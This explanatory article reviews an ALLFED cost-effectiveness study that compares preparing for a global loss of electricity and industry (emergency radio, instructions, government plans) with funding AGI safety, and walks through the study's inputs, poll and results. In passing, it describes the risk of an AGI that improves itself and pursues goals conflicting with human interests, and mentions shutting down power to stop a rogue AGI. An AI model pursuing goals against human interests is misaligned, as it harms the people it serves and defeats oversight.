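# Ross Tieman and ALLFED on preparing for the loss of industry compared with AGI safety

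## What Tieman and his co-authors proposed, and why they chose AGI safety as the comparison

Farming, transport and water supply depend on electricity. A disaster that cut power to a continent or the whole world for months or years would stop most machines and supply chains. In November 2019 Ross Tieman of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies how to keep people fed after global catastrophes, posted a draft paper on how much good it would do to prepare for such a loss of industry. His co-authors were David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg and Joshua Pearce. They compared this preparation with AGI safety, which is work to prevent a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every intellectual task humans can.

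In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues argue that the next dollar spent on preparation does more for humanity's long-term future than a dollar added to the roughly $3 billion they expected AGI safety to receive. In the same summary, they wrote that AGI safety is the more important cause and should get more money in total. Both can be true because a field's first dollars can go to its cheapest and most useful tasks. By their count, preparation had received the equivalent of less than $100,000, mostly in volunteers' time, so nearly all of those tasks remained undone. The advantage shrinks as spending on preparation grows, and in one of their two models, the last dollar of the proposed package did about as much good as an additional dollar for AGI safety.

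### ALLFED and the history of the paper

Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED and is first author of both the draft and the published paper. Tieman was the draft's corresponding author and listed ALLFED as his affiliation. Sandberg worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Pearce was an engineering professor at Michigan Technological University. Two of the four belonged to an organization that stood to gain if donors accepted the argument. The authors acknowledge their ties to research on loss of industry and note that two of them had also published on AGI safety.

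Much of ALLFED's research concerns resilient foods, such as mushrooms, which people could produce even if smoke or dust blocked the sun. It also advises governments. Denkenberger (2025) reports in *ALLFED emergency appeal* that in 2024 ALLFED submitted 16 academic papers and supported officials in countries including Britain and Argentina. He wrote the appeal after ALLFED's main funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, shifted its priorities toward AI safety and cut its support. He still held the 2019 position that AI safety should get more money in total, but that an additional dollar for resilience remains competitive at recent funding levels.

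The 2019 draft appears to be Tieman's only post arguing which causes donors should put first. His other known post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a site where people debate how to do the most good with limited resources, is *2021 ALLFED highlights* (Tieman, 2021), an annual update and funding appeal. In it he asks for money for projects including research on backup plans for a loss of electricity, but does not compare them with AGI safety.

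Tieman's draft took its method from Denkenberger, who posted a model on the EA Forum in 2017 that compared food for sun-blocking catastrophes, such as nuclear winter, with AGI safety. That version counted only one route to lasting harm, in which civilization collapses and never recovers. Denkenberger (2018), *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, added two more: a catastrophe might make later ones more likely, or it might worsen the values that people eventually build into AGI. Denkenberger also surveyed researchers on global catastrophic risk and reported a second version of the model by Sandberg. Tieman's draft kept this design, with two sets of inputs for the disaster and a single model of AGI safety adapted from the Oxford Prioritisation Project. It applied the design to the loss of industry, on which even fewer people were working.

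Tieman posted the draft on 17 November 2019 on both the EA Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site whose users have a strong interest in AI risk. One early reader objected to the draft's claim of "99%-100% confidence" in its conclusion, calling such confidence crazy if meant literally. The reply was that the software rounds up to 100%, and that the figure should stand as a result of the model. This confidence is the share of simulation runs in which preparation comes out ahead of AGI safety, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

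Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues published the final version, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, in the *European Journal of Futures Research* on 20 September 2021. They kept the draft's main results and added a step-by-step scenario in which a pandemic causes the grid to fail, with a longer case study in an appendix. They also addressed European policymakers directly, noting that the European Union accounts for $2.3 trillion of the world's $13.7 trillion in manufacturing value added. They described loss of industry as an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes human extinction or permanent collapse more likely without necessarily causing it alone.

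### How industry could fail, and food with it

The authors consider disasters of two sizes. The smaller disables about 10% of global industry, and the larger disables nearly all of it.

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which could knock out electricity over part of a continent. One or two weapons might disable an entire country, so a weak state could use them against a much stronger one. Several such explosions, set off in a world nuclear war or by terrorists who had seized warheads, could disable grids worldwide.

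Solar storms threaten the large transformers connected to long transmission lines, and have destroyed some. The Carrington event, a solar storm in 1859, damaged telegraph lines, the only electrical infrastructure of the time, and people saw the aurora as far south as Cuba and Jamaica. A storm of that size today could disable grids at high latitudes, and with them perhaps 10% of global industry. Denkenberger and colleagues cite evidence of two much stronger storms in the past 2,000 years and say a storm that strong could cause the loss of industry worldwide.

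Attackers could also damage a grid directly. In 2013 a sniper disabled 17 transformers at a California substation that supplied Silicon Valley. Repairs and improvements took about a month and cost the utility roughly $100 million. Replacing a large custom-built transformer can take months or years. Hackers can attack remotely. The authors mention a power cut in Ukraine that evidence linked to a computer virus, and Stuxnet, a worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges. They call a coordinated attack that stops industry worldwide conceivable, but this is an extrapolation from local events, and they knew of no quantitative estimate of its probability.

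In the pandemic scenario, the grid is intact at first, but illness, fear and quarantine keep utility workers at home. Over several weeks the remaining crews fall behind on storm repairs, so small blackouts accumulate. Eventually the mismatch between supply and demand grows large enough to trigger automatic shutdowns at power stations, which have too few staff to restart. The resulting large blackout takes down telephones, the internet, water utilities and fuel extraction. Without those, nobody can deliver the parts needed to repair the grid. The authors concede that governments could send soldiers to fill the empty posts, but add that in a severe enough pandemic people might have good reason to abandon crowded industrial workplaces anyway.

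Without industry, food would run short because modern harvests depend on manufactured fertilizer, pesticides and fuel, and the world stores only a few months' supply of food. Jessica Mörsdorf and Denkenberger later modeled the effect on maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and ALLFED (2021) summarized their work before publication. They estimated that yields would fall by 10–30% in the first year, while farmers still had stocks of fertilizer and fuel, and by 34–43% once those ran out. Some heavily industrialized farming regions would lose up to 95%, while most African countries would lose little. They consider these figures optimistic because they lacked data on some important factors.

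Denkenberger and colleagues estimate pre-industrial yields at about 1.3 dry tons per hectare per year and argue that even these smaller harvests could feed everyone on Earth. Transporting the food would be harder, because most people in cities live far from the fields and trucks would have no fuel. They propose planting potatoes and lentils closer to where people live, fertilizing with ash from wood dug out of landfills, fitting cargo ships with sails and hitching animals to cars. To clear new farmland without machines, people could strip a ring of bark from each tree, wait for the trees to dry out and burn them. Many of these ideas are still theoretical, and the authors guess that only thousands of people have heard of them.

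### What the money would buy

The authors define preparation as spreading and testing that knowledge before a disaster. It consists of emergency radio, instructions and government plans.

The radio network would cost about $5 million. Ten large two-way shortwave stations, each with backup power, could transmit across oceans to 4,000 smaller receivers, each connected to a laptop and a printer to print the messages. About 80% of the world's population would live within 40 kilometers of a receiver, roughly a day's journey without motor transport. Operators would have to keep the equipment unplugged from the grid, since a pulse could otherwise destroy it. The authors called the system "REcovering Civilization Using Radio" in the draft, but changed "REcovering" to "REtaining" in the published paper, which better fits the aim of preventing a collapse. The cost estimate excludes any contribution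 from amateur radio. The authors estimate that up to 1.5 million amateur shortwave stations may exist, but nobody knows how many would be unplugged and have working backup power when a pulse struck.

The first broadcast would tell people that a plan exists and that they should not panic. Instructions would follow for filling cleaned bathtubs while the water towers still hold water, treating the water with bleach or boiling it, keeping warm, building a wood-burning stove, making hand tools from scrap, and converting a light vehicle so that a horse or cow can pull it. Tieman and his co-authors want researchers to test all of these messages on people with no training and rewrite whatever confuses them.

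Government planning means deciding in advance who would move where, since many city dwellers would have to go to places with water, shelter and eventually food. A computer could work out the cheapest arrangement from maps, but getting regions to accept the newcomers would take negotiation and binding promises beforehand. Tieman and his co-authors suggest the planning would cost $1 million to $30 million, by analogy with planning for a sun-blocking catastrophe.

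The whole package would cost about $30 million in Model 1, which relies largely on Denkenberger's inputs and a conference poll, and an average of $50 million in Model 2, which uses Sandberg's inputs. The first steps would cost far less. For example, someone could collect existing instructions for making farm tools by hand and send them to a few governments and to owners of unplugged shortwave radios. Much of the case for spending the first dollars rests on cheap steps like these. Related work still lacked money six years after the draft. In November 2025, ALLFED listed a $30,000 demonstration of technology for basic survival after an infrastructure collapse among projects that might not happen without donations.

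Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that hardening the world's electric grids against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost about $100 billion, or 2,000 to 3,300 times as much as preparation. They scaled this figure up from an estimate of $20 billion for the US, and it excludes protection against hackers. Hardening might prevent a loss of power, whereas preparation helps people survive one. They say they would rather prevent the collapse, but they doubt that governments will pay for hardening soon, and they want a backup in case it fails. They also set aside preventing nuclear war, because it already attracts billions of dollars a year, and storing years' worth of food, because that would be expensive and slow, and buying up the food would worsen hunger now.

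### Why AGI safety

Most people who fund work on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent collapse, would not have thought to compare emergency radios with AI research. Tieman and his co-authors did so because AGI safety was the strongest competitor they could find. Many people in the existential risk community ranked AGI as the greatest such risk, and the community's donors gave more to AGI safety than to work on any other, although biosecurity received more when all funders were counted. The concern is that an AGI able to do every human task could also reprogram itself, improve rapidly and pursue goals that conflict with human interests. If preparing for the loss of industry could compete with AGI safety, it would have a strong claim to a share of the money. A favorable comparison with asteroid defense or climate policy would have been less useful to these donors,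 because they already gave those causes lower priority.

Denkenberger and colleagues point out that donors who fund AGI safety also fund work on engineered pandemics and asteroids, for which published estimates of cost-effectiveness were much lower, though the pandemic estimate was deliberately cautious. AGI safety is therefore a demanding comparison, and preparing for the loss of industry could be somewhat less cost-effective and still merit funding.

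The authors also needed a familiar comparison because their unit of measurement is hard to interpret. They measure benefits as a percentage of far future potential, the total value that humanity's long-term future could hold, because nobody can credibly estimate that value in absolute terms. The results are often around a trillionth of that value per dollar, and few readers could judge whether such a number is large or small. It is easier to understand that a dollar spent on one cause does more than a dollar spent on another.

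The unit still confused at least one reader of the 2019 post, who asked how a percentage loss of far future potential relates to a percentage change in existential risk. If a catastrophe would either destroy the whole future or leave it intact, the two match, and lowering its probability by one percentage point saves 1% of the potential. Far future potential also covers partial damage, such as a recovery that leaves humanity with worse values, so a disaster can cause a substantial loss even if people almost certainly survive it.

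The two causes overlap more than a direct comparison suggests. In the published paper, Tieman and his co-authors call AGI an independent risk but also mention that people might deliberately shut down the world's electricity to stop a rogue AGI. In his 2025 appeal, Denkenberger added that attackers using AI could disrupt electricity and industry, and argued that resilience would therefore stay competitive with AI safety even if advanced AI arrives soon.

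## How much of the long-term future preparation could save

Preparation does lasting good only if industry fails while the radios and plans still work, the failure would damage humanity's long-term prospects, and preparation prevents some of that damage. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate each of these separately and multiply them:

*Benefit per dollar = yearly probability of the catastrophe × years the preparation lasts × share of far future potential lost × share of that loss averted ÷ cost*

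They do the calculation once for a global loss of industry and once for a loss of about 10%, then combine the two. Almost every input is a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which means that whoever chose the range saw a one-in-20 chance that the true value lies below it and the same chance that it lies above. Most inputs follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve in which a few very high values pull the mean above the median.

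| Input | Model 1: range (mean) | Model 2: range (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10–70 million ($30 million) | $5–150 million ($50 million) |
| Years the preparation lasts | 10–50 (25) | 5–50 (20) |
| **Global loss of industry** | | |
| Yearly probability | 0.01–1% (0.3%) | 0.05–0.15% (0.09%) |
| Far future potential lost | 3–30% (16%) | 5–10% (7%) |
| Share of that loss averted | calculated from a poll (40%) | 1–5% (3%) |
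| **Loss of about 10% of industry** | | |
| Yearly probability | 0.1–10% (3%) | 0.1–1% (0.4%) |
| Far future potential lost | 0.03–40% (13%) | 0.001–0.1% (disputed below) |
| Share of that loss averted | 3–30% (12%) | 2–10% (5%) |

### Multiplying the averages

Multiplying the means for a global loss gives a rough check on the scale of the results, whereas the authors ran the calculation 32,000 times with inputs drawn from the ranges.

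In Model 2, a 0.09% yearly probability over 20 years gives a 1.8% chance that industry fails while the preparation lasts. Such a failure would reduce far future potential by 7%, so the expected loss is about 0.13%. Preparation averts 3% of that loss, or roughly 0.004% of far future potential. Dividing this by $50 million gives a benefit of about 8 in 10 trillion per dollar.

The same steps in Model 1 give a 7.5% chance of failure over 25 years, an expected loss of 1.2% and a saving of 0.48%. Dividing the saving by $30 million gives about 1.6 in 10 billion per dollar, roughly 200 times the figure for Model 2.

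The largest single cause of this gap is the share of the loss averted, which is 40% in Model 1 and 3% in Sandberg's model. That difference accounts for a factor of 13. The other four inputs together account for a factor of 16, mostly because Model 1 has a higher yearly probability and a larger loss. Model 1 would therefore still give a far higher estimate if Sandberg had accepted the poll's 40%.

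Without the cost and the number of years, the shortcut gives the value of having the preparation in place for one year. With the smaller disasters included, that value is 0.066% of far future potential in Model 1 and 0.00019% in Model 2. Denkenberger and colleagues report means of 0.07% and 0.00017% for each year by which the world speeds up its preparation, so the shortcut reproduces their simulation well.

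It does less well per dollar, especially in Model 2. Sandberg's cost range runs from $5 million to $150 million, and the cheap runs raise the average benefit per dollar by more than the expensive runs lower it. Allowing for this roughly triples Model 2's result. With the smaller disasters also included, Model 1's result is then about 300 times higher, which matches the reported 2.5 orders of magnitude.

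### How often industry might fail

The evidence on probability is best for solar storms, but even there it conflicts. Denkenberger and colleagues cite Roodman's estimate of 0.033% a year for a storm the size of the Carrington event, and Lingam and Loeb's estimate of 0.1% a year for a flare 20 times as powerful. The two estimates cannot both be right, because the stronger event should be rarer. Hayakawa and colleagues propose that Carrington-sized storms recur in less than a century, and a storm of about that size narrowly missed Earth in 2012. At a workshop he led at the 2018 EA Global conference in London, Denkenberger gave a chance of around 1% a year, about 30 times Roodman's figure.

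The authors infer the risk of an electromagnetic pulse from the risk of nuclear war. They cite Barrett and colleagues' mean estimate of 1.7% a year for a full-scale war between the US and Russia. Far more pairs of countries could use a single pulse than could fight a war on that scale, so they expect the chance of a pulse to be substantial. This inference is suggestive at best, because a country that could use such a weapon may never do so. As with cyberattacks, the authors knew of no numerical estimates for a loss of the internet, a pandemic that seriously disrupts trade, or a conventional world war that destroys much industry without going nuclear.

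From this they estimated a 3% yearly chance of the smaller disaster in Model 1, compared with 0.4% in Model 2. The lower number fits history better. Since the Second World War, no disaster has knocked out a tenth of the world's electricity and industry for months. The chance of going 80 years without one would be about 9% if the risk were a steady 3% a year, and about 73% if it were 0.4%. The record is an imperfect guide, since for most of that period attackers could not have disabled a grid over the internet.

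The estimated chance of losing industry globally is based mainly on two extreme solar storms in the past 2,000 years, or about 0.1% a year. Sandberg's mean is almost the same. Model 1's mean of 0.3% allows for other causes, such as several electromagnetic pulses at once or a pandemic that empties workplaces everywhere. Sandberg's range is surprisingly narrow, with a top only three times its bottom, even though nobody has measured how often a storm that strong would disable industry worldwide.

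The number of years is easier to defend. Shortwave radios have few moving parts and can work for decades, and eBay still has working sets from the 1960s. Instructions for hand tools don't go out of date. Government plans are more fragile because officials leave, so the authors would spend some of the money on training replacements. Sandberg's mean is slightly lower because he took a cautious view of how long the radio equipment would last.

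### What the conference audience was asked

The 16% loss and the 40% improvement in Model 1 come from a poll at EA Global in San Francisco in 2018. After a presentation, the audience estimated how much a global loss of industry would reduce far future potential, first with current preparation and then after the world had spent about $30 million on getting ready. When a forum reader asked where the numbers came from, Tieman described the respondents as existential risk researchers, but Denkenberger and colleagues describe them as a conference audience that included many people with knowledge of existential risk.

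Respondents chose among four ranges: under 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and 10% to 100%. The authors replaced each answer with the geometric mean of its range, rounded to one digit, so an answer in the top range became 30%. Each run of the simulation then drew from the resulting list of answers.

Half of the respondents chose the top range, and their answers contribute 15 of the 16 percentage points in the average, so the result depends almost entirely on the value the authors assigned to that range. The average would be about 6% if all of those respondents had meant 10%, and about 28% if they had meant 55%, the middle of the range.

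Coding also distorts the answers to the second question. The poll asked how large the loss would be with preparation, not what share of it preparation would avert, and the authors calculated the 40% from the two sets of answers. A person whose estimate fell from 11% to 9% would move down one range, from a coded 30% to 3%, and count as expecting a 90% reduction. Someone whose estimate fell from 90% to 15% would stay in the top range and count as expecting no reduction. The 40% is therefore a loose summary of what the audience believed, whether or not the audience was right.

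People who discussed the question at more length had practical doubts. At the London workshop, Denkenberger asked small groups to imagine an electromagnetic pulse over the eastern United States, first without preparation and then with $30 million spent on it beforehand. He told them that without industry, US farmers might get only a third as much food from the same land. One group doubted that people would be able or willing to follow instructions, except perhaps in rural areas or where local government still functioned. Its members also worried that many people in cities would die before anyone could work out how to distribute food. Another group noted that the money came to about ten pence per American and suggested training farmers who could teach others. A third thought that preparation might turn a permanent setback into a delay. These were quick reactions to a regional disaster, so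 they can't settle the number for a global one, but they identify conditions that preparation would have to meet to work.

Sandberg's 3% allows for a great deal to go wrong, and he was similarly cautious about ALLFED's existing work. To measure the effect of new money, the study first estimates how much of the loss ALLFED's papers and workshops would already avert in a global disaster. Model 1 uses a mean of 0.1% and Model 2 uses 0.004%. These figures are low because few people knew of the work, and several pulses at once could take down the internet before anyone could look it up. Sandberg gave particular weight to scenarios in which people could not communicate. The proposed radio network is meant to solve that problem. Much of the disagreement over 3% and 40% could therefore depend on whether the network would work and whether untrained people could use the information it broadcast, both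 of which researchers could test.

### When only a tenth of industry fails

The poll did not cover the smaller disaster, so for Model 1 Denkenberger and colleagues borrowed a result from a survey of researchers on global catastrophic risk. The mean estimate in that survey was that a 10% shortfall in the world's food would reduce far future potential by 13%. Denkenberger's team reasoned that losing a tenth of industry could cut food production by about a tenth, and that either disaster might lead to instability and then to full-scale nuclear war.

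They also explain why the match is poor. If the blackout hit mainly rich countries, people there would probably have to give up most meat, and farmers would feed less grain to animals. That alone could cut the demand for food by about 10%, leaving no shortage. The authors also say it is unclear whether other countries would help, do nothing or invade. One of the London groups thought an invasion of the US unlikely, since the western half of the country would still have power and the navy would still have its aircraft carriers.

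The survey's 13% is almost as high as the poll's 16% for the loss of nearly all industry, although the two figures come from different people answering different questions. The 13% is also an average that a few pessimists pull upward. A lognormal range of 0.03% to 40% has a median of only about 1%. In Table 1, the upper limit is higher for the smaller disaster (40%) than for the global one (30%). The authors attribute this to the poll's coding, which capped answers in the top range at 30%.

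This borrowed number matters because Model 1 makes the smaller disaster ten times as likely as the global one, and by the shortcut above, the smaller disaster accounts for about 70% of the model's total benefit. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, Model 1's result depended more on this number than on any other input.

Sandberg's figures for the same input are inconsistent. The text gives a mean loss of 0.4%, but his range in Table 1 is 0.001% to 0.1%, and a lognormal distribution with those limits has a mean of about 0.03%. The lower mean fits the rest of the paper. It makes preparation for the smaller disaster about 35 times less cost-effective than preparation for the global one, in line with the paper's figure of 1.5 orders of magnitude. A mean loss of 0.4% would make the difference less than threefold. The 0.4% in the text may be a copying error, since it is also Sandberg's mean yearly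 probability for this disaster.

The two models also adjust for foreign aid in opposite directions. Model 1 lowers the share averted from 40% to 12% for the smaller disaster, because outside help would leave less for preparation to add. Sandberg raised his estimate from 3% to 5%, because he thought outside help would make the plans more likely to succeed.

### Whether civilization would recover

Denkenberger and colleagues consider it unlikely that a loss of industry would kill everyone directly. The harm to the long-term future would come mainly if cities and cooperation beyond the clan also disappeared. They cite a definition of collapse that includes short-term thinking, widespread conflict, and the end of government and long-distance trade.

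They give three reasons why survivors might never rebuild. Earlier generations have used up the fossil fuels and minerals that were easiest to reach, although landfills would still contain metals. The climate may not stay as stable as it has been for the past 10,000 years, when civilization developed. The catastrophe might also permanently destroy technical and economic knowledge. A long collapse would also leave people exposed to an asteroid or a supervolcanic eruption that an industrial society might survive.

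Tieman told the forum reader that these arguments were meant as evidence that recovery from collapse is unlikely, which is a stronger claim than the model needs. The percentages in Table 1 measure the damage from losing industry, and civilization might survive that loss. If losing industry led to collapse half the time and half of all collapses were permanent, the damage would be 25%, more than either model's average. If civilization eventually recovered from nine in ten collapses with its prospects intact, the damage would be 10% even if losing industry always caused a collapse. Sandberg's 7% is compatible with that optimistic view of recovery, but the poll's 16% requires either a more pessimistic view or some other lasting harm.

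One of the two other harms in the 2018 model by Denkenberger and his coauthors is that AGI could end up with worse values. They note a reason to worry less about this harm, which is that a global loss of industry would greatly delay AGI and give bad values time to fade. This argument is weaker for the smaller disaster, since AI research could continue in the places that still had power.

The reader also questioned the other harm, an increase in later catastrophes. In the 2019 draft, Denkenberger and colleagues had attributed this increase to trauma and given global totalitarianism as an example. The reader thought that people who had lived through one catastrophe would surely work harder to prevent the next. Tieman replied that survivors would be living in small groups, struggling for food, water and shelter, and could hardly coordinate worldwide against future risks without their old technology.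 He added that harsh conditions might favor stable but repressive societies that could prevent rebuilding, especially if a dominant group still held some of the old machines. He also said that much about life after a collapse is unknown.

The reader accepted this, but the answer applies only if civilization has already collapsed. After a regional blackout, most governments would still be working, and the public would have just seen how vulnerable a grid can be. The reader's first intuition is reasonable in that case, and it counts against a loss as high as 13% for the smaller disaster.

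### Whether preparation, or its absence, could backfire

Awareness of a backup plan might make a catastrophe more likely or more severe, an effect known as moral hazard. Utilities and governments might put less effort into protecting the grid if they thought people could manage without it. Awareness could also make a catastrophe less likely, because terrorists who wanted to destroy civilization might not attack if they knew it would survive. Denkenberger and colleagues had no data on either effect. In Model 1 they let moral hazard change the benefit by up to about 3% in either direction, with a mean of zero, and Sandberg set it to exactly zero. These adjustments are small compared with the 200-fold disagreement, and moral hazard would have to cancel a large part of the benefit to change the comparison much.

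Another reader of the draft suggested that losing industry might improve humanity's prospects. Building more powerful AI takes supercomputers, but much of the work on making it safe does not, so a collapse could slow the dangerous research more than the safety research. On this view, the delay hardly matters, because another thousand years on Earth would barely change what humanity could eventually do with the resources of space. The reader also jokingly proposed burying a supercomputer for later use, but dropped the idea to avoid encouraging anyone to cause a collapse deliberately.

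The reply granted that a loss of industry could be beneficial and suggested adjusting the moral hazard input to allow for it. But it gave two reasons to doubt this. A world without industry would have fewer defenses against asteroids and supervolcanoes, and it could support far fewer AGI safety researchers, who would be doing mathematics on paper. If civilization collapsed, there would be no safety research.

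The second reason is stronger, because a delay helps only if people use it to learn how to make AI safe, or at least preserve what they already know. Still, the possible gain is large compared with the numbers in the model. Suppose an AI catastrophe would destroy the whole future. A delay that lowered the chance of that catastrophe by seven percentage points would cancel the entire 7% loss in Model 2. The 3% adjustment for moral hazard can't represent such a gain, and neither can the ranges for far future potential lost, because a lognormal distribution never falls below zero. The poll had the same limitation, since the lowest answer available to a respondent who expected a benefit was a loss of "under 0.1%".

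## How a dollar for preparation is compared with a dollar for AGI safety

To compare the two causes, Denkenberger and colleagues also had to estimate the share of far future potential that one more dollar for AGI safety would save. They adapted a model from the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a volunteer research group that spent January to May 2017 working out how to give away £10,000 to do the most good. The group drew on work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and wrote the model to evaluate donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AGI safety organization. Sittler and Jacob L, the project's director and secretary, later judged in *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review* that the project's impact had fallen short of their expectations in many areas but that it had produced useful quantitative models.

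The four authors used the same AGI model in a companion paper on food for sun-blocking catastrophes, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022). They defended the choice by arguing that no other credible public model estimated the effect of AGI safety on the far future. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, later began developing a public tool that evaluates work on existential risk alongside global health and animal welfare.

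### What another AGI safety researcher would achieve

The model treats a donation as a way to pay for researchers:

*Benefit per dollar = share of far future potential at risk from AGI × share of that risk averted by one more researcher × researchers eventually gained for each one added ÷ cost of a research career*

The companion paper lists these inputs, again with ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

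| Input | Range (mean) |
|---|---|
| Total existential risk over the next 100 years | 2.3–38% (16%) |
| Share of that risk due to AGI | 6.4–58% (26%) |
| Existential risk from AGI, estimated directly | 0.8–20% (8%) |
| Safety researchers by the time risky AGI is developed | 90–1,000 (500) |
| Share of bad outcomes averted by doubling all safety work | 0.1–10% (3%) |
| Researchers eventually gained for each one added now | 0.75–5 (2.3) |
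| Cost of a research career | $3–10 million ($6 million) |

Multiplying the total risk by AGI's share gives about 4%, compared with 8% from the direct estimate. Tieman and colleagues gave the 4% twice as much weight, because splitting the question into two parts forces more thought. The combined estimate is about 5.4%.

If a second group of 500 researchers would avert 3% of that risk, each of them averts 0.006% on average. The first to join averts about 1.4 times the average, because the authors assume that each addition to a field achieves less than the one before. Each new researcher also draws others into the field, making a total of 2.3 researchers. One more researcher today therefore averts about 0.019% of the AGI risk, or 0.001% of far future potential. Dividing by $6 million gives roughly 1.7 in a trillion per dollar. The same shortcut gave 0.8 in a trillion for preparation in Model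 2 and 160 in a trillion in Model 1, counting only a global loss of industry.

The authors expected AGI safety to receive $3 billion, which matches the cost of 500 careers at $6 million each. In 2022 they called this figure conservative because donors had already pledged over $1 billion.

Some of the modeling choices favor AGI safety. The model includes the extra researchers who follow a new recruit as a benefit but leaves out the cost of paying them. It also covers AGI risk over a century, but assumes preparation can be useful for only 20 to 25 years. Denkenberger and colleagues use the longer period because a donation to AGI safety supports a whole career, and because the arrival of AGI would cut short the usefulness of food preparation anyway, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology.

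Denkenberger and colleagues also changed the Oxford model. They raised the cost of a researcher, replaced some badly behaved probability distributions, dropped one calculation method, and estimated the effect of an additional researcher instead of the average one. They report that these changes together roughly doubled the cost-effectiveness of AGI safety, which worked against their own conclusion. The changes also made the estimate much more uncertain, because the method they kept had a far wider range than the one they dropped. In the 2022 version, the estimated benefit of AGI safety is about twice as high again, so the inputs above show how the calculation works but don't exactly reproduce the 2021 results.

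The 2021 paper describes the AI of its day as narrow, meaning that a system could generally do only one specific task, such as playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!* That description is out of date now that a single model can write software, tutor students and prove theorems. The calculation didn't use it as an input, but if AGI arrived earlier, there would be less time to train safety researchers and less time for preparation to prove useful.

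The authors used the same model to estimate the cost of saving a life today. They estimated that if an AGI catastrophe would kill 9 billion people, AGI safety would save a life for $16 to $12,000, compared with $900 to $7,000 for the global health programs evaluated by the charity GiveWell. They concluded that AGI safety deserves more money even from donors who care only about people now alive. If AGI safety received that money, the next dollar spent on it would achieve less, and preparation would compare better. The authors had no direct estimate of the lives preparation would save, only an analogy with their earlier work on food.

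### The next dollar, the average dollar and the last dollar

The previous section covered the average dollar of a $30 million or $50 million package. To estimate the value of the next dollar, Denkenberger and colleagues assumed logarithmic returns, meaning that if a field has already spent *S* dollars, the good done by the next dollar is *k*/*S*, where *k* is a constant for that field. Each doubling of total spending then adds the same benefit.

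Preparation had received about $100,000, so its next dollar is worth *k*/$100,000. The next $30 million, which would bring the total to $30.1 million, is worth *k* × ln(301), or about 5.7*k*, an average of *k*/$5.3 million per dollar. The next dollar is worth about 50 times that average, and the last, at *k*/$30.1 million, about a sixth of it. For the $50 million package in Model 2, the formula gives about 80 times the average for the next dollar, while the paper reports 70 times. Both give a sixth for the last dollar.

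The first of these multiples depends on what counts as money already spent. The authors acknowledge that organic farmers and Open Source Ecology, a project that designs essential equipment people can build from scratch, may have done tens of millions of dollars' worth of relevant work. They consider this when valuing the last dollar but not the next one, because nobody had yet taken cheap steps such as sending farm-tool instructions to governments. If $1 million of the earlier work were counted, the next dollar would be worth about nine times the average in Model 1 instead of 50 times.

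### The results

The simulations gave these 5th and 95th percentiles for the benefit per dollar, in trillionths of far future potential:

| Spending | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, average over $30 million (Model 1) | 0.4 | 3,000 |
| Preparation, average over $50 million (Model 2) | 0.1 | 8 |
| AGI safety, next dollar after $3 billion | 0.008 | 5 |

Model 1 has by far the widest range. Its upper end is about 8,000 times its lower end, compared with 80 times for Model 2 and 600 times for AGI safety.

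Two measures compare preparation with AGI safety. Confidence is the share of runs in which preparation has the higher benefit per dollar. The ratio of means is preparation's average benefit per dollar divided by that of AGI safety.

| Dollar spent on preparation | Model 1: ratio of means | Model 1: confidence | Model 2: ratio of means | Model 2: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar | 5,000 | 99+% | 20 | 99% |
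| Average dollar | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
| Last dollar | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |

In both models, the next dollar does more good if spent on preparation than on AGI safety by either measure, but the amount worth spending differs. Under logarithmic returns, the ratio of means falls to 1 once preparation has received 5,000 × $100,000, or $500 million, in Model 1, but only $2 million, about 4% of the package, in Model 2. If donors care about average benefit, Sandberg's inputs support only a small first round of funding.

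The ratios also explain how the paper can call AGI safety more important and still recommend preparation. The $3 billion expected for AGI safety is 30,000 times what preparation had received. If doubling either budget did the same amount of good, the next dollar spent on preparation would do 30,000 times as much good as the next dollar spent on AGI safety. It does only 5,000 times as much in Model 1 and 20 times as much in Model 2. Dividing 30,000 by these figures shows that doubling the AGI safety budget does about six times as much good as doubling preparation's in Model 1, and about 1,500 times as much in Model 2.

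Both models favor early spending, so Tieman and his coauthors suggest using some of the money to find out whether the rest is worth spending. They also want most of it spent within a few years, because an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm could come at any time and experts in fields such as shortwave radio already exist.

### How preparation can win most runs and lose on average

In Model 2, the average dollar spent on preparation produces more benefit than one spent on AGI safety in 76% of runs, but the mean benefit of preparation is only a fifth that of AGI safety. A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose preparation always produces one unit of benefit per dollar, while AGI safety produces 0.2 units in three runs out of four and 20 units in the fourth. Preparation then produces more benefit in 75% of runs, but AGI safety averages just over five units per dollar.

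Denkenberger and colleagues consider the confidence figures more robust, because the ratio of means is sensitive to how uncertain each side is. A rough check that is not part of the paper supports this. Fitting a lognormal curve to each pair of percentiles in the table above and comparing the curves gives a confidence of about 74% for Model 2's average dollar, close to the published 76%. The results for the other five confidence figures are within about five percentage points of the published values.

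For the ratio of means, the fitted curves give about 1.6 for Model 2's average dollar, which would make preparation the better cause, but the paper gives 0.2. For Model 1, they give about 1,000 instead of 100. Both published ratios are eight to ten times lower than the fitted ones, which suggests the difference comes from the AGI safety estimate, the one thing the models share. The fitted curve for AGI safety has a mean of about 1.4 trillionths per dollar, but the published ratios imply a mean of around 10 trillionths, twice the 95th percentile. Most of AGI safety's average benefit must therefore come from fewer than 5% of the runs.

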